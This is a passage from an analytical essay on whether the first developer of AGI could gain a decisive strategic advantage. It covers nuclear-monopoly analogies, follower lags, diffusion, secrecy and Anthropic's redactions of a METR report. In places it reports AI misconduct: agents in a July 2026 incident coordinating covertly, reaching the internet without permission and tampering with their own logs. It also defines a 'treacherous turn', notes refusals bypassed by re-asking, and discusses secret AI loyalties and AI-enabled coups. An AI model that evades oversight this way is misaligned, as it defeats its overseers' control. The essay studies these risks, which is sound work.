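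Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to dominate the world, whether or not anyone uses it. A holder who uses it may create what he calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major problems of global coordination. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a summary of his chapter on the subject, adds that very capable AI does not necessarily give anyone such an advantage. If thousands of competing customers control the copies of a system, the copies do not act together.

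Bostrom's argument for a single winner begins with earlier races for strategic technologies, such as bombs and space projects. In his table of these races, the lag between the leader and those following it ranges from a few months to a few years. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States launched its own less than four months later. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964 (Shulman 2011), so the shortest gap between one power and the next was three years.

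With lags like these, the leader would probably finish a takeoff of days or weeks before any follower began one, but followers would be taking off at the same time if takeoff lasted decades. In a takeoff of intermediate length, a follower may start before the leader has finished and still be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence, for the reason shown in the table of gaps. *The polarity problem draft* also compares speed and lag in this way for AI systems that seek power.

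Bostrom also gives reasons why the leader might be hard to catch. Members of a human organisation may betray its secrets, whereas the parts of an AI that share one goal have no reason to. Even a rival that watched the leader closely might need months to adopt the leader's approach. A reader of Grace's summary objected that a government with access to the leader's code could simply run it. Slight differences between computers might make this harder, but the delay would be much shorter than the time needed to develop a new system.

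Christiano disputes how large a gap a small group could achieve. In a reply that Grace included with the summary, he estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. That would make its work worth about ten trillion dollars, which he later noted was still a modest fraction of world output. He argues that new technologies usually spread because their owners earn more by selling them widely than by keeping them. However, a developer that spends 100 billion dollars a year would need only a hundredfold gain to reach the same ten trillion.

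Another reader replied that a project need not outproduce the world if it can overpower the world's armies or steal what others produce. Christiano thought it more likely that states would confiscate the assets of an economically dominant company. But he agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could give someone a decisive advantage, especially if the changes surprised most of the world. They therefore disagree about power largely because they expect takeoff to happen at different speeds.

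Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether any level of AI is decisive by itself. If capability rises through numbered levels, an AI at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Whoever builds AGI first would then gain very little power over a close follower.

### The American nuclear monopoly

In *The free world must prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. The comparison supports his prediction less than it seems to, because the United States did not come to dominate the world while it alone had nuclear weapons. Its monopoly lasted more than four years, from its first test on 16 July 1945 to the Soviet Union's on 29 August 1949.

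American leaders did have proposals for using the monopoly. According to *Superintelligent takeover*, a Dialogue Review article based on Bostrom's chapter, the mathematician John von Neumann and, at times, the philosopher Bertrand Russell supported preventive nuclear war. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* quotes a passage in which von Neumann is sure that Soviet spies had obtained many details of the bomb's design. He expected war to become inevitable once the Soviet Union had an arsenal. The United States instead proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946, which would have put nuclear weapons under an international agency and removed the right to veto penalties for violations. Stalin rejected the plan because opponents could outvote the Soviet Union.

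One explanation for the outcome is that the gap was too small. In 1948 the United States still had fewer than 100 atomic bombs and relied on fairly slow aircraft to deliver them. The Soviet Union had air defences and a huge army in Europe, and had survived losing much of its territory and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. On this view, the Americans had the better weapon but not a decisive strategic advantage. Wu (2022) uses the case this way in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, and adds that a rival usually needs less time to develop a way to resist domination than the leader needs to dominate.

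The other explanation is that the United States could have dominated and chose not to. Dialogue Review emphasises the loss of life and the immorality of destroying some twenty Soviet cities, and the likely lack of public support. It also gives Bostrom's two general reasons for restraint: people rarely risk everything they have for an even chance of doubling it, and a faction inside a movement may turn against its leaders. Bostrom thinks neither would necessarily hold back an AI. If this explanation is right, the outcome in the 1940s depended heavily on who held the monopoly.

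Historians cannot test which explanation is correct, and both may be partly true. A larger arsenal would have made victory more likely, but it would not have made the deaths more acceptable. The 1940s do show that being the only one with a weapon for a few years does not automatically lead to ruling everyone else.

Shulman argues that if an intelligence explosion sped up progress enough, a gap like the one between the early nuclear powers would let the leader secure its monopoly with far less money and far fewer deaths than it would have taken the United States. At ten times the usual pace, a four-year lead would equal 40 years of ordinary progress, roughly the difference between the bombers of 1949 and the stealth aircraft of 1989.

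But a hard takeoff may begin with a much shorter lead. At ten times the usual pace, a four-month lead equals 40 months of ordinary progress, which is shorter than the American nuclear monopoly. For a four-month lead to equal the 30 years that Kokotajlo considers decisive, progress would have to be about 90 times as fast as usual, in weapons as well as software.

### Retaliation, factories and coalitions

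The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to answer an American attack with in 1945, but a leader in AI would face several states that have them. A state has a second-strike capability if it can survive a nuclear attack and respond with a devastating one of its own. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace call this capability the main limit on the power that AI could give a state. They compare the leader's position with that of the United States today, which has an economy about 15 times the size of Russia's but still cannot force Russia to give way on matters that Russia considers vital.

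Lalwani describes three ways to remove a rival's second strike. An attacker could find and destroy all the rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or build defences that stop the missiles. AI might help with each. For example, it could scan satellite images for mobile launchers much faster than human analysts, which would greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search. Defenders can respond cheaply by covering roads with netting, building decoys or driving the launchers faster.

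Submarines are harder to find, because seawater blocks radar, the oceans cover tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are very quiet. An attacker also has to find them all at once. Suppose a rival has ten at sea and a search system has an independent 95 per cent chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. Winter-Levy says a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one could be ruinous for the attacker.

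The attacker also cannot rehearse a first strike, or test malware against the launch network, on the real target, although it can test a search algorithm on its own submarines. A president told that an AI knew the position of every enemy weapon would have to risk the country on an untested claim. A superintelligent adviser might be right and still fail to persuade anyone to act. This obstacle is weaker if people have already handed military decisions to AI.

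A hard takeoff makes retaliation a less reliable safeguard. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI creates new threats to nuclear forces faster than states can adapt. Covering the ocean with sensors or building large missile defences takes time, and rivals would see it happening. But a state could secretly get better at analysing data it already collects, leaving rivals exposed without their knowing it. Even then, the leader's advantage might last only months, and its armed forces would need time to test the new system, change their doctrine and rehearse.

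Retaliation does not directly protect countries without nuclear weapons or powerful allies, and it does not stop a company from gaining control of its own government. In his review, Kokotajlo says he had in mind a corporation, probably already taken over by its own AIs, that takes over the government through lobbying and activism made more effective by advanced technology. He was not imagining a corporation at war with the United States. In a comment on Grace's summary, he says that a few hundred Spaniards could not have conquered the Aztec and Inca empires without many local allies, but that an AI might find human allies too.

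Conventional military power also takes time, because new weapons have to be manufactured. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and doubt that AI will quickly produce military dominance. On this view, strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, so a better design has little effect until factories have produced it in quantity, and progress in robotics has been fairly slow. If the factories need two years and the follower is four months behind, the follower will have similar designs long before the leader has its new army. Cyberattacks, persuasion and better use of existing weapons could avoid this delay.

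Rivals can also combine, but Kokotajlo thought in 2019 that sharing AI research would be harder than organising a trade embargo, because research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would in effect be another project, which could itself gain a decisive advantage.

How much a coalition helps depends on the size of the gap. In the r = 2 example, the leader is five times as capable as a follower when it has a month left before t*. If capabilities added up, five equal followers could together match it. With three days left, it would take 41. Capabilities probably do not add up this way, because Tadepalli's point about the limits of numbers applies here too. A coalition would therefore have to form early, when the leader's eventual superiority was still in doubt and followers had less reason to join.

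Fear of being dominated might unite the leader's rivals anyway, or drive one of them to act alone. If states believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, they have a reason to attack a leading project before it succeeds. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) includes this danger in its case against racing. Sabotage or a missile strike on a data centre could halt a project almost at once, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. A leader whose computers are in a few known buildings may therefore be most vulnerable just before its gap becomes decisive.

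The developer also has to remain in control of its system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an intelligence explosion makes this harder because developers have less time for caution. A faster takeoff can turn a short lead into a larger gap, but it also makes it more likely that the AI, rather than its developer, will hold the resulting power.

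## Soft takeoff, the spread of designs and the worth of being first

When a takeoff lasts years, a developer with a lead of a few months will not be the only one with AGI for long. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, think a soft takeoff is more likely to put AGI in many hands, because a company that builds AGI commercially will probably license copies for many uses and its competitors will have time to catch up.

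A licence gives a customer much less than a competitor gets by catching up. The owner of a model can cut off a customer who rents access to it at any time. Someone who has the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run and alter the model without permission. Building the next model also requires knowing how to train such a model and having the computers to do it.

### How designs spread

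A published paper makes an idea available to everyone at once, though readers may need months to train a system that uses it. In 2017 Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, but OpenAI was the first to turn it into a commercial product. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) describes how companies later became more secretive. OpenAI withheld the size and architecture of GPT-4, citing competition as well as safety. After ChatGPT appeared, Google began to hold back its AI papers until it had turned the research into products.

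Staff who change employers take with them know-how that papers leave out, such as why a large training run failed. Vipra and Korinek think new companies have to hire some people from the market leaders, because researchers need years to acquire the expertise. This is expensive, since few people will leave a leading company for a lagging one without a large pay rise. Hiring would spread less know-how if AI did most of the research, because departing employees might not understand much of what it had discovered.

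When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can download the finished system within hours or days, but they can't learn from the weights alone how to train a better one. The leader rarely releases its best model, while companies further behind have more reason to release theirs. According to Vipra and Korinek, Meta gave its models away because it was not the first mover and wanted to become the main company in open-source AI. Other companies give models away and charge for the computers that run them.

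A follower can also train its model on the outputs of a rival's model, which researchers call distillation. It can start the day the rival releases its model to customers, and it copies much of the model's behaviour without the weights. But a follower can't copy abilities that the rival keeps from the public. British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the size of the gap. This would make sense if the American models usually refuse customers' requests to attack software, because their outputs would then contain few examples to learn from.

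Theft can spread weights, code and unpublished research together. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in a little over two hours. Getting access without being caught takes much longer. A thief who gets only the weights has one model and falls behind again when the leader trains the next, so theft matters most when a single model could be decisive, as in a hard takeoff.

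Even without any of this, a follower learns something useful when it sees that a method works. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that an open model needed more than a year to match GPT-4. But the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, only four months after OpenAI demonstrated this kind of model with o1-preview. Nobody can say how much of that speed came from independent rediscovery, since competitors could also read papers and query OpenAI's public models.

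Followers may also need much less computing power. In a table of estimates by Epoch AI, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher in January 2026 than xAI's Grok 4 had in July 2025. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train its model, and xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶, or about 86 times as many, though Epoch AI labels the Grok figure speculative. Training GPT-5 took only about 11 times as much computing power as training Kimi K2.5, and GPT-5 scored nearly two points higher.

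### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure a follower's lag by finding when a leading model first reached the follower's current score. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier. The best model with private weights in April scored about 159.

The table shows recent estimates. The British figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the October figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports an estimate by the American standards agency NIST.

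| Comparison | Lag | Source and period |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models behind the leaders, general ability | 3 months | Epoch AI, earlier estimate |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, general ability | 4 months | Epoch AI, January to May 2026 |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, cyber tasks | 6 to 10 months | AISI, most of 2025 |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months | AISI, July 2026 |
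| Open-weight models behind closed ones, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Chinese models behind American ones | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | Epoch AI, since 2023 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the best American models | about 8 months | NIST, April 2026, in Inc. Russia |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short cyber tasks as the best models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the second result less weight because it rests on fewer tests, and because a model can get stuck if it lacks hacking skill or if it can't keep a long plan going. The American institute CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the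 best open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

A short lag does not mean that the follower will soon reach the leader's current level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of general ability, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But by then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. If the leader makes a large leap the day after a follower's release, the follower's measured lag stays the same while the capability gap grows. AISI therefore warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the leaps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

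The latest evidence on China is mixed. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that the best Chinese models were only 3 per cent behind in October, down from 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. The estimate, by Bloomberg Intelligence, uses scores on the LiveBench test, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had 81.1 and the best Anthropic model had 83.4. The gap may be larger than it looks from these scores. If they are out of 100, DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so DeepSeek's lost 14 per cent more. Only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese.

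In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. This is compatible with a narrow gap in October, but it is a reason not to assume that the recent trend will continue. Epoch AI's average of seven months is a better guide to the lag in calendar time than the percentages are, though its range of 4 to 14 months is wide.

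A gap that has closed can open again. Abiri (2025) concludes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that technological leads disappear within months, citing figures from Stanford's 2025 AI Index in which the American lead shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. But Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 15 per cent in early 2026. The two series may not be comparable, but together they fit a pattern in which leaders pull ahead with a new method and followers catch up by copying it.

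All these lags also depend on what developers release. If a leader uses a new model privately for three months before selling it, and a follower releases an equally good model four months later, the true lag is seven months, unless the follower held its own model back too. Followers would find it much harder to keep up if the leader stopped selling its best systems.

### Why "many holders" may mean a handful

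Training a leading model costs so much that few organisations can attempt it. Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate of over 100 million dollars for GPT-4, and Abiri cites an OpenAI analysis in which a single five-gigawatt data centre could cost 100 billion dollars. Once a company has trained a model, serving another customer is cheap, which favours large sellers. If training costs 1 billion dollars and each unit of use costs 1 dollar, a company that sells a billion units spends an average of 2 dollars per unit, while one that sells 100 million spends 11.

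Vipra and Korinek predicted from costs like these that the market would have very few leaders, with intense competition just behind them. That is roughly what has happened. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, November 2026) counted three leading American developers and dozens of strong Chinese ones. But the number of Chinese developers may fall. The Business Times describes a Chinese market with more than 1,100 language models and a brutal price war, where the industry may not make a profit until 2030. The analyst it quotes thinks a shakeout will be necessary.

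Computing power also limits what an organisation can do with a finished model. If OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, as Chan and colleagues estimate, an organisation with the same model and a thousandth of the computing power could run 20,000. Both would have AGI, but the second would make much slower progress in research.

Someone who needs only a few successful attempts is much less limited by computing power. In AISI's tests, one long attempt at a simulated cyberattack cost about 85 dollars with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated 1.19 dollars with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude. AI that can do serious damage may therefore spread much more widely than AI that can compete with the leader's research.

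Export controls are the main way the United States tries to use the need for computing power against its rivals. They restrict sales to China of advanced chips, such as Nvidia's, but they don't stop Chinese developers from reading papers, downloading weights or questioning public models. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, thinks China's progress raises doubts about how useful the controls are. He attributes part of that progress to researchers adapting their models to Chinese hardware. DeepSeek, for instance, announced in September that it was working with Huawei on software for Huawei's AI chips, according to Inc. Russia.

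This evidence comes from a period in which people did most of the research and followers could easily copy the leaders. If automated researchers take over, the number a country can run will depend on its chips, so a shortage would directly slow its research. Controls that now delay Chinese developers by a few months could then delay them much longer. But a longer takeoff also gives China more time to build its own chip industry, so the controls are least reliable in a very soft takeoff.

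### The economics of being first

Economists have found advantages in both leading and following. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists the main ones. The first company can protect its invention with patents or secrecy, make it hard for customers to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers before others do. A later company can build on the first one's research, see what customers want and wait until the regulations are clearer. Some economists think the advantages of following are often larger, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first in AI may bring no advantage.

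Whether the leader or a rival profits more depends a lot on how long the leader has no competition and how cheaply the rival can copy its model. Suppose a model is useful for a year. The leader spends 10 billion dollars to develop it, earns 2 billion a month until a rival arrives, and then earns 0.5 billion a month. The rival spends only 1 billion because it knows what works, and it also earns 0.5 billion a month.

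| Lag | Leader's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 billion | 3 billion |
| 4.5 months | 2.75 billion | 2.75 billion |
| 7 months | 6.5 billion | 1.5 billion |

The amounts are invented, but the example shows why a few months matter so much. In this market, following would pay better at the lag Epoch AI measured for open-weight models, while leading would pay better at the average lag of Chinese developers. The leader would also do better at any lag if its customers found it hard to switch.

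Vipra and Korinek draw on a theory in which the advantage of being first depends on how fast the technology advances and the market grows. In 2023, they thought the market was growing quickly and the technology was advancing rather slowly, apart from occasional leaps. In such a market, the first company keeps its advantage only if it spends heavily on products, marketing and distribution. OpenAI was the clear leader then, after ChatGPT's early success, but Anthropic, which entered the market later, has since increased its revenue much faster and won a large share of the market.

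Self-improving AI could change this. Vipra and Korinek expect it to make technological change rapid and sustained, so that only companies that invest even more in research, production and distribution would keep a lasting advantage. Being first would still not be enough by itself, but the cost of staying ahead could drive out most competitors.

The value of being first also depends on whether the race ends. Askell and colleagues suggest that AI development may be a perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead and none wins permanently. A soft takeoff fits this much better than a hard one. In a soft takeoff, the first company to build AGI would have a valuable product for a while, but it would soon have to defend its position against others with AGI.

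### What the first developer still decides

Even if others soon catch up, the first developer makes some choices before anyone else can. Its software interfaces may become the technical standard, because customers build their products around whatever is available. Changing these products later is expensive, so competitors have a reason to make their systems compatible. A fault in the first system could then spread too. Vipra and Korinek warn that when many businesses rely on the same model, the economy can fail in many places at once.

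Safety practice seems to spread much less reliably than capability. If the first developer publishes good tests and shows that they are affordable, regulators can require other developers to run them. But a follower can copy the leader's abilities and leave out its precautions. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, and the testers usually got past the refusals by asking again. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped with cyberattacks without resistance. With open weights, even good precautions may not last, because users can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

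The first developer also chooses whether to publish its design, and publication can't be undone. If it keeps the design private, defenders have time to repair weaknesses before others have a similar system. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for such repairs, and the lags it measured were four to seven months. After that, anyone else with a similar system can publish its design, and the first developer can't prevent it.

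The first developer's dealings with its government may have a longer-lasting effect. If officials take over the project, other governments are likely to consider doing the same with their own companies. Voluntary inspections may become the usual arrangement if officials settle for those instead. Rules written for the first developer can also suit later ones badly. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's new voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly leaves out open-source ones. This gap is serious because open-source models can't be withdrawn after release, which makes reviewing them beforehand especially useful.

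### The case for many holders

Cotton-Barratt and Ord think a world with many holders would probably stay closer to the existing balance of power, at least in the short term. This would leave more time to work on safety. It would also be less vulnerable to a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong enough to succeed. If one holder's system did this, others might be able to resist it. They consider it unclear whether many holders would be better overall.

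They are more confident that a slow takeoff would help. Researchers would know what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable, and public concern might multiply total safety work by hundreds. These benefits come from having more time and would exist even if only one party held AGI, so they support a soft takeoff but not spreading AGI widely.

Whether multiple AGI systems protect against a single failure depends on how the designs spread. Ten developers who rediscovered AGI independently might have systems with different faults, but if nine of them copied the first system's weights or trained on its outputs, all ten systems could share the same fault and fail in the same situation. Those two methods are the fastest ways to spread AGI to many developers, but they also produce the least variety.

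Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, writing about open-source AGI in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in 2012, thought that nobody could guarantee a friendly AGI but that developers could improve the odds. One of their recommendations was to keep the early stages of self-improvement slow, with close human involvement. Openness helps by letting outsiders inspect the design and object to it, but it also makes a slow pace hard to enforce, because anyone can copy the code and go faster.

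There is some practical evidence that wide access helps defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same Next Web article considers this overstated, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital, for example, can't change its methods in a week as a ransomware gang can. The Hugging Face case only partly supports Delangue's argument, since a technology company can use a new model much more easily than a hospital can.

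### The case against many holders

Having many holders makes it harder for one of them to dominate the rest, although Kokotajlo thinks this could still happen in a soft takeoff. But some harms require only one careless or malicious holder. Suppose ten organisations have AGI, and the first developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe while each of the others has a 3 per cent chance. If these risks are independent, the total risk is

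1 − 0.99 × 0.97⁹ ≈ 24.7 per cent

If the first developer became perfectly safe, the total would fall only to 24.0 per cent. Halving the risk from each of the other nine instead would cut it to about 13.6 per cent. For harms of this kind, who develops the technology first matters much less than how careful the later developers are. The calculation is too pessimistic where defence works well, because it leaves out any protection that careful holders could give the world, such as repairing software before an attack.

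Competition could also make each holder less careful. Askell and colleagues explain that testing a system and delaying its release cost money and take time, which matters more if being first is valuable. Makers of ordinary products have some incentive to be careful, because customers avoid dangerous products and injured people can sue. These pressures are weaker for AI because most customers can't judge how safe a complex model is, and an accident may harm people who never used it. Each company might prefer that everyone took more care, but fear losing business if it does so alone.

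Fast diffusion both weakens and strengthens the incentive to cut corners on safety. It weakens it by making being first less valuable, because others soon have the same technology. But it also keeps competitors close together, and a follower that can copy the leader in four months puts constant pressure on it, even if neither can expect to win for good. Askell and colleagues note that a company with a large lead has less reason to trade safety for speed. Vipra and Korinek similarly think that producers may take safety risks more seriously when there are few of them.

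Abiri argues that countries shouldn't give up regulation to stay ahead, because leads are short. If a rival catches up within months, the country has accepted a lasting risk for a temporary advantage. This argument is convincing for a soft takeoff with lags of four to seven months. It would be much weaker if the leader could develop superintelligence in that time.

Whether holders can agree to be careful depends partly on how many there are. Askell and colleagues think cooperation is easier when companies trust each other, lose little if a partner breaks the agreement and gain little by breaking it themselves. Checking on a handful of companies with enormous data centres is much easier than checking on dozens, so the cost of computing power may help by keeping their number small. But an agreement would not bind people who run released weights on their own computers, and a single developer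 outside the agreement could release them.

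## Hard takeoff, secrecy and the identity of the first developer

In a soft takeoff, the care that later developers take can matter more than who came first. In a hard takeoff there may be no later developers, or none whose systems can stand up to the leader's. The argument that the first developer's identity then matters a great deal has three premises:

1. The takeoff ends before anyone else catches up.
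2. The developer can keep the decisive methods and models to itself.
3. The developer can direct the system it has built.

If all three premises hold, and superintelligence brings as much power as many people expect, the developer's aims, competence and accountability will shape the outcome for everyone. A shorter takeoff gives rivals less time to catch up or steal anything, which makes the first two premises more likely. But it also gives the developer less time to test each new system, which makes the third less likely.

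### Catching up in time

The leading developer can be further ahead of some rivals than others. Suppose a takeoff lasts three months, the second American company is six weeks behind the first, and the best Chinese developer is seven months behind. The second company starts its own takeoff when the leader is halfway through, but the Chinese developer has not started when the leader finishes. The United States would then fairly clearly have the first superintelligence, but it is much less clear that the leading company would be the only one to have it for long.

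*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect the first developer of superintelligence to gain overwhelming power. On this view, the leader's advantage grows once AI does most of the research. But the gap closes once progress levels off, so the leader stays ahead permanently only if it stops its rivals before then. Supporters think it could do so by threatening or attacking rival AI programmes.

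The first premise therefore implies that the leader will have a period of superiority, and what happens next depends on how the leader is willing to use it. A developer that refused to attack anyone might build AGI first, only for others to catch up soon afterward.

Chan and colleagues give reasons why the leader's advantage might not last long enough to use. AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics and cyber operations long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give everyone else more warning. Even generally superhuman AI might have to wait for experiments, materials and permits, so followers could catch up before the leader had turned its designs into anything usable.

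### Models that only their makers use

Companies already use their best models privately before they sell them. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks when staff got access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from the model's release. The news site Tom's Hardware describes an internal Anthropic test, repeated with each new model, of how much the model can speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview, still unreleased, made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Nobody outside the company has audited these figures. If they are roughly right, Anthropic had a far better tool for AI research than any its customers could use.

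Three newer models finished training between July and October 2026, and The Indian Express still described all three as unreleased in November. Anthropic had therefore kept the first to itself for at least three months, as long as the whole takeoff in the example above. METR also found an unreleased model from 2022, so the practice is not new.

The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, adds that companies run their AI with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as members of the public do. The number is a loose guess, but a company with more computing power can do much more than its customers even with the same model, so releasing the model would not remove this second advantage.

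Companies have a strong reason to release their models today because they need the revenue, but that reason could weaken in a hard takeoff. A chip that serves a customer cannot run an automated researcher at the same time, and rivals can train their own models on the answers that customers receive. A company that withdrew its best products would alarm its customers and investors, but it could avoid this by continuing to sell older models and keeping new ones for research.

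Chan and colleagues point out that companies use the relevant AI systems internally first, and could automate much of their research without governments or anyone else outside noticing. Current reporting laws either do not properly cover a company's use of AI in its own research or do not specify what it must report. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but coverage is uneven.

### What Anthropic redacted

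Anthropic shared a great deal of information with METR for its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to thezvi, METR's staff could even see which employees Anthropic credited with particular advances. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it that was not already public. In the version published in November 2026, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. thezvi notes that METR had no other recourse.

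Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish adds that the information is commercially sensitive. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thinks that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about.

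Anthropic's removal of material from the report makes outside checking considerably harder. METR says the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than it considers ideal, and Infobae reports METR's admission that the report does not achieve transparency about the evidence. Much of the removed material has several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations are unsure how to fit it together. Outsiders who might interpret it differently cannot examine it.

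Anthropic's reason is good if the methods would speed up its rivals. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and outsiders cannot tell which redactions protect the world and which protect the company. Either way, the redactions are some evidence for the second premise, since Anthropic would have little reason to hide methods every rival already had.

A developer's public report can also be less precise than its private one. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one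 of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling, and readers of the public version could not see how close the company was to it, even though the public statement may well have been true.

A developer can keep secrets from its rivals and still share them with governments and outside evaluators. thezvi supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the American Congress subpoena Anthropic, and says Congress should want the full report. Chan and colleagues propose standard reports to governments and independent auditors, covering, for example, how much of the research AI does and how the company supervises the AI systems it uses internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants outside evaluators to work inside the leading laboratories, and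 Sam Altman of OpenAI has said he supports giving them the kind of access employees have.

Any such arrangement would have to exist before a hard takeoff began. METR's assessment took 11 weeks, nearly as long as a three-month takeoff.

### Keeping thieves out for three months

A short takeoff is easier to keep secret than a long one. If there is a 5 per cent chance each month that someone steals the decisive model, the chance that no one steals it is 86 per cent over three months (0.95³) and 16 per cent over three years (0.95³⁶). But the monthly chance of theft would probably rise, because an intelligence service that believed a takeoff had begun would try much harder to steal the model. At 20 per cent a month, the chance of avoiding theft for three months falls to about 51 per cent. Spies might also be in place from the start, as Soviet spies were in the Manhattan Project.

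How much a thief gains depends on its computing power. In the earlier example where the exponent r is 2, the leader's system becomes ten times as good between one month before t* and three days before it. A thief that stole the model a month before t* and could only run it would have a tenth of the leader's capability three days before t*. But a thief with as much computing power as the leader, and the skill to use it, could continue the research from the stolen model and would be behind only by the time it took to steal the model and get it running. Secrecy therefore matters most against a few rich rivals, which are also the most able to pay for a serious attempt at theft.

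Automated research would prevent some leaks, because fewer employees would need to know how the newest system worked. It would also create a new risk, because the AI systems doing the research would have access to nearly everything. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents cyber tests to complete in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. Agents that escape a laboratory's network could take its secrets with them, so a developer that cannot control its AI may also be unable to keep its methods secret.

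It seems possible for a developer to keep a model secret from other companies for three months, since Anthropic has kept one unreleased for at least that long. Keeping it secret from a determined state is much less certain, and outsiders cannot know whether a foreign intelligence service already has a copy.

### Power without other people's cooperation

If the first developer finished early, kept its methods secret and controlled the result, its aims would matter more than those of earlier rulers, because it would need far fewer people to carry them out. Presidents, generals and chief executives depend on soldiers, officials and employees, who can refuse.

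Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), examines what could happen when AI is better than top human experts at the skills needed to seize power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. The people most likely to attempt a coup would be leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and they might succeed even in an established democracy. Three things would make this easier:

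- Leaders could replace staff with an AI workforce that was loyal only to them.
- Someone could give an AI a secret loyalty that was hard to detect.
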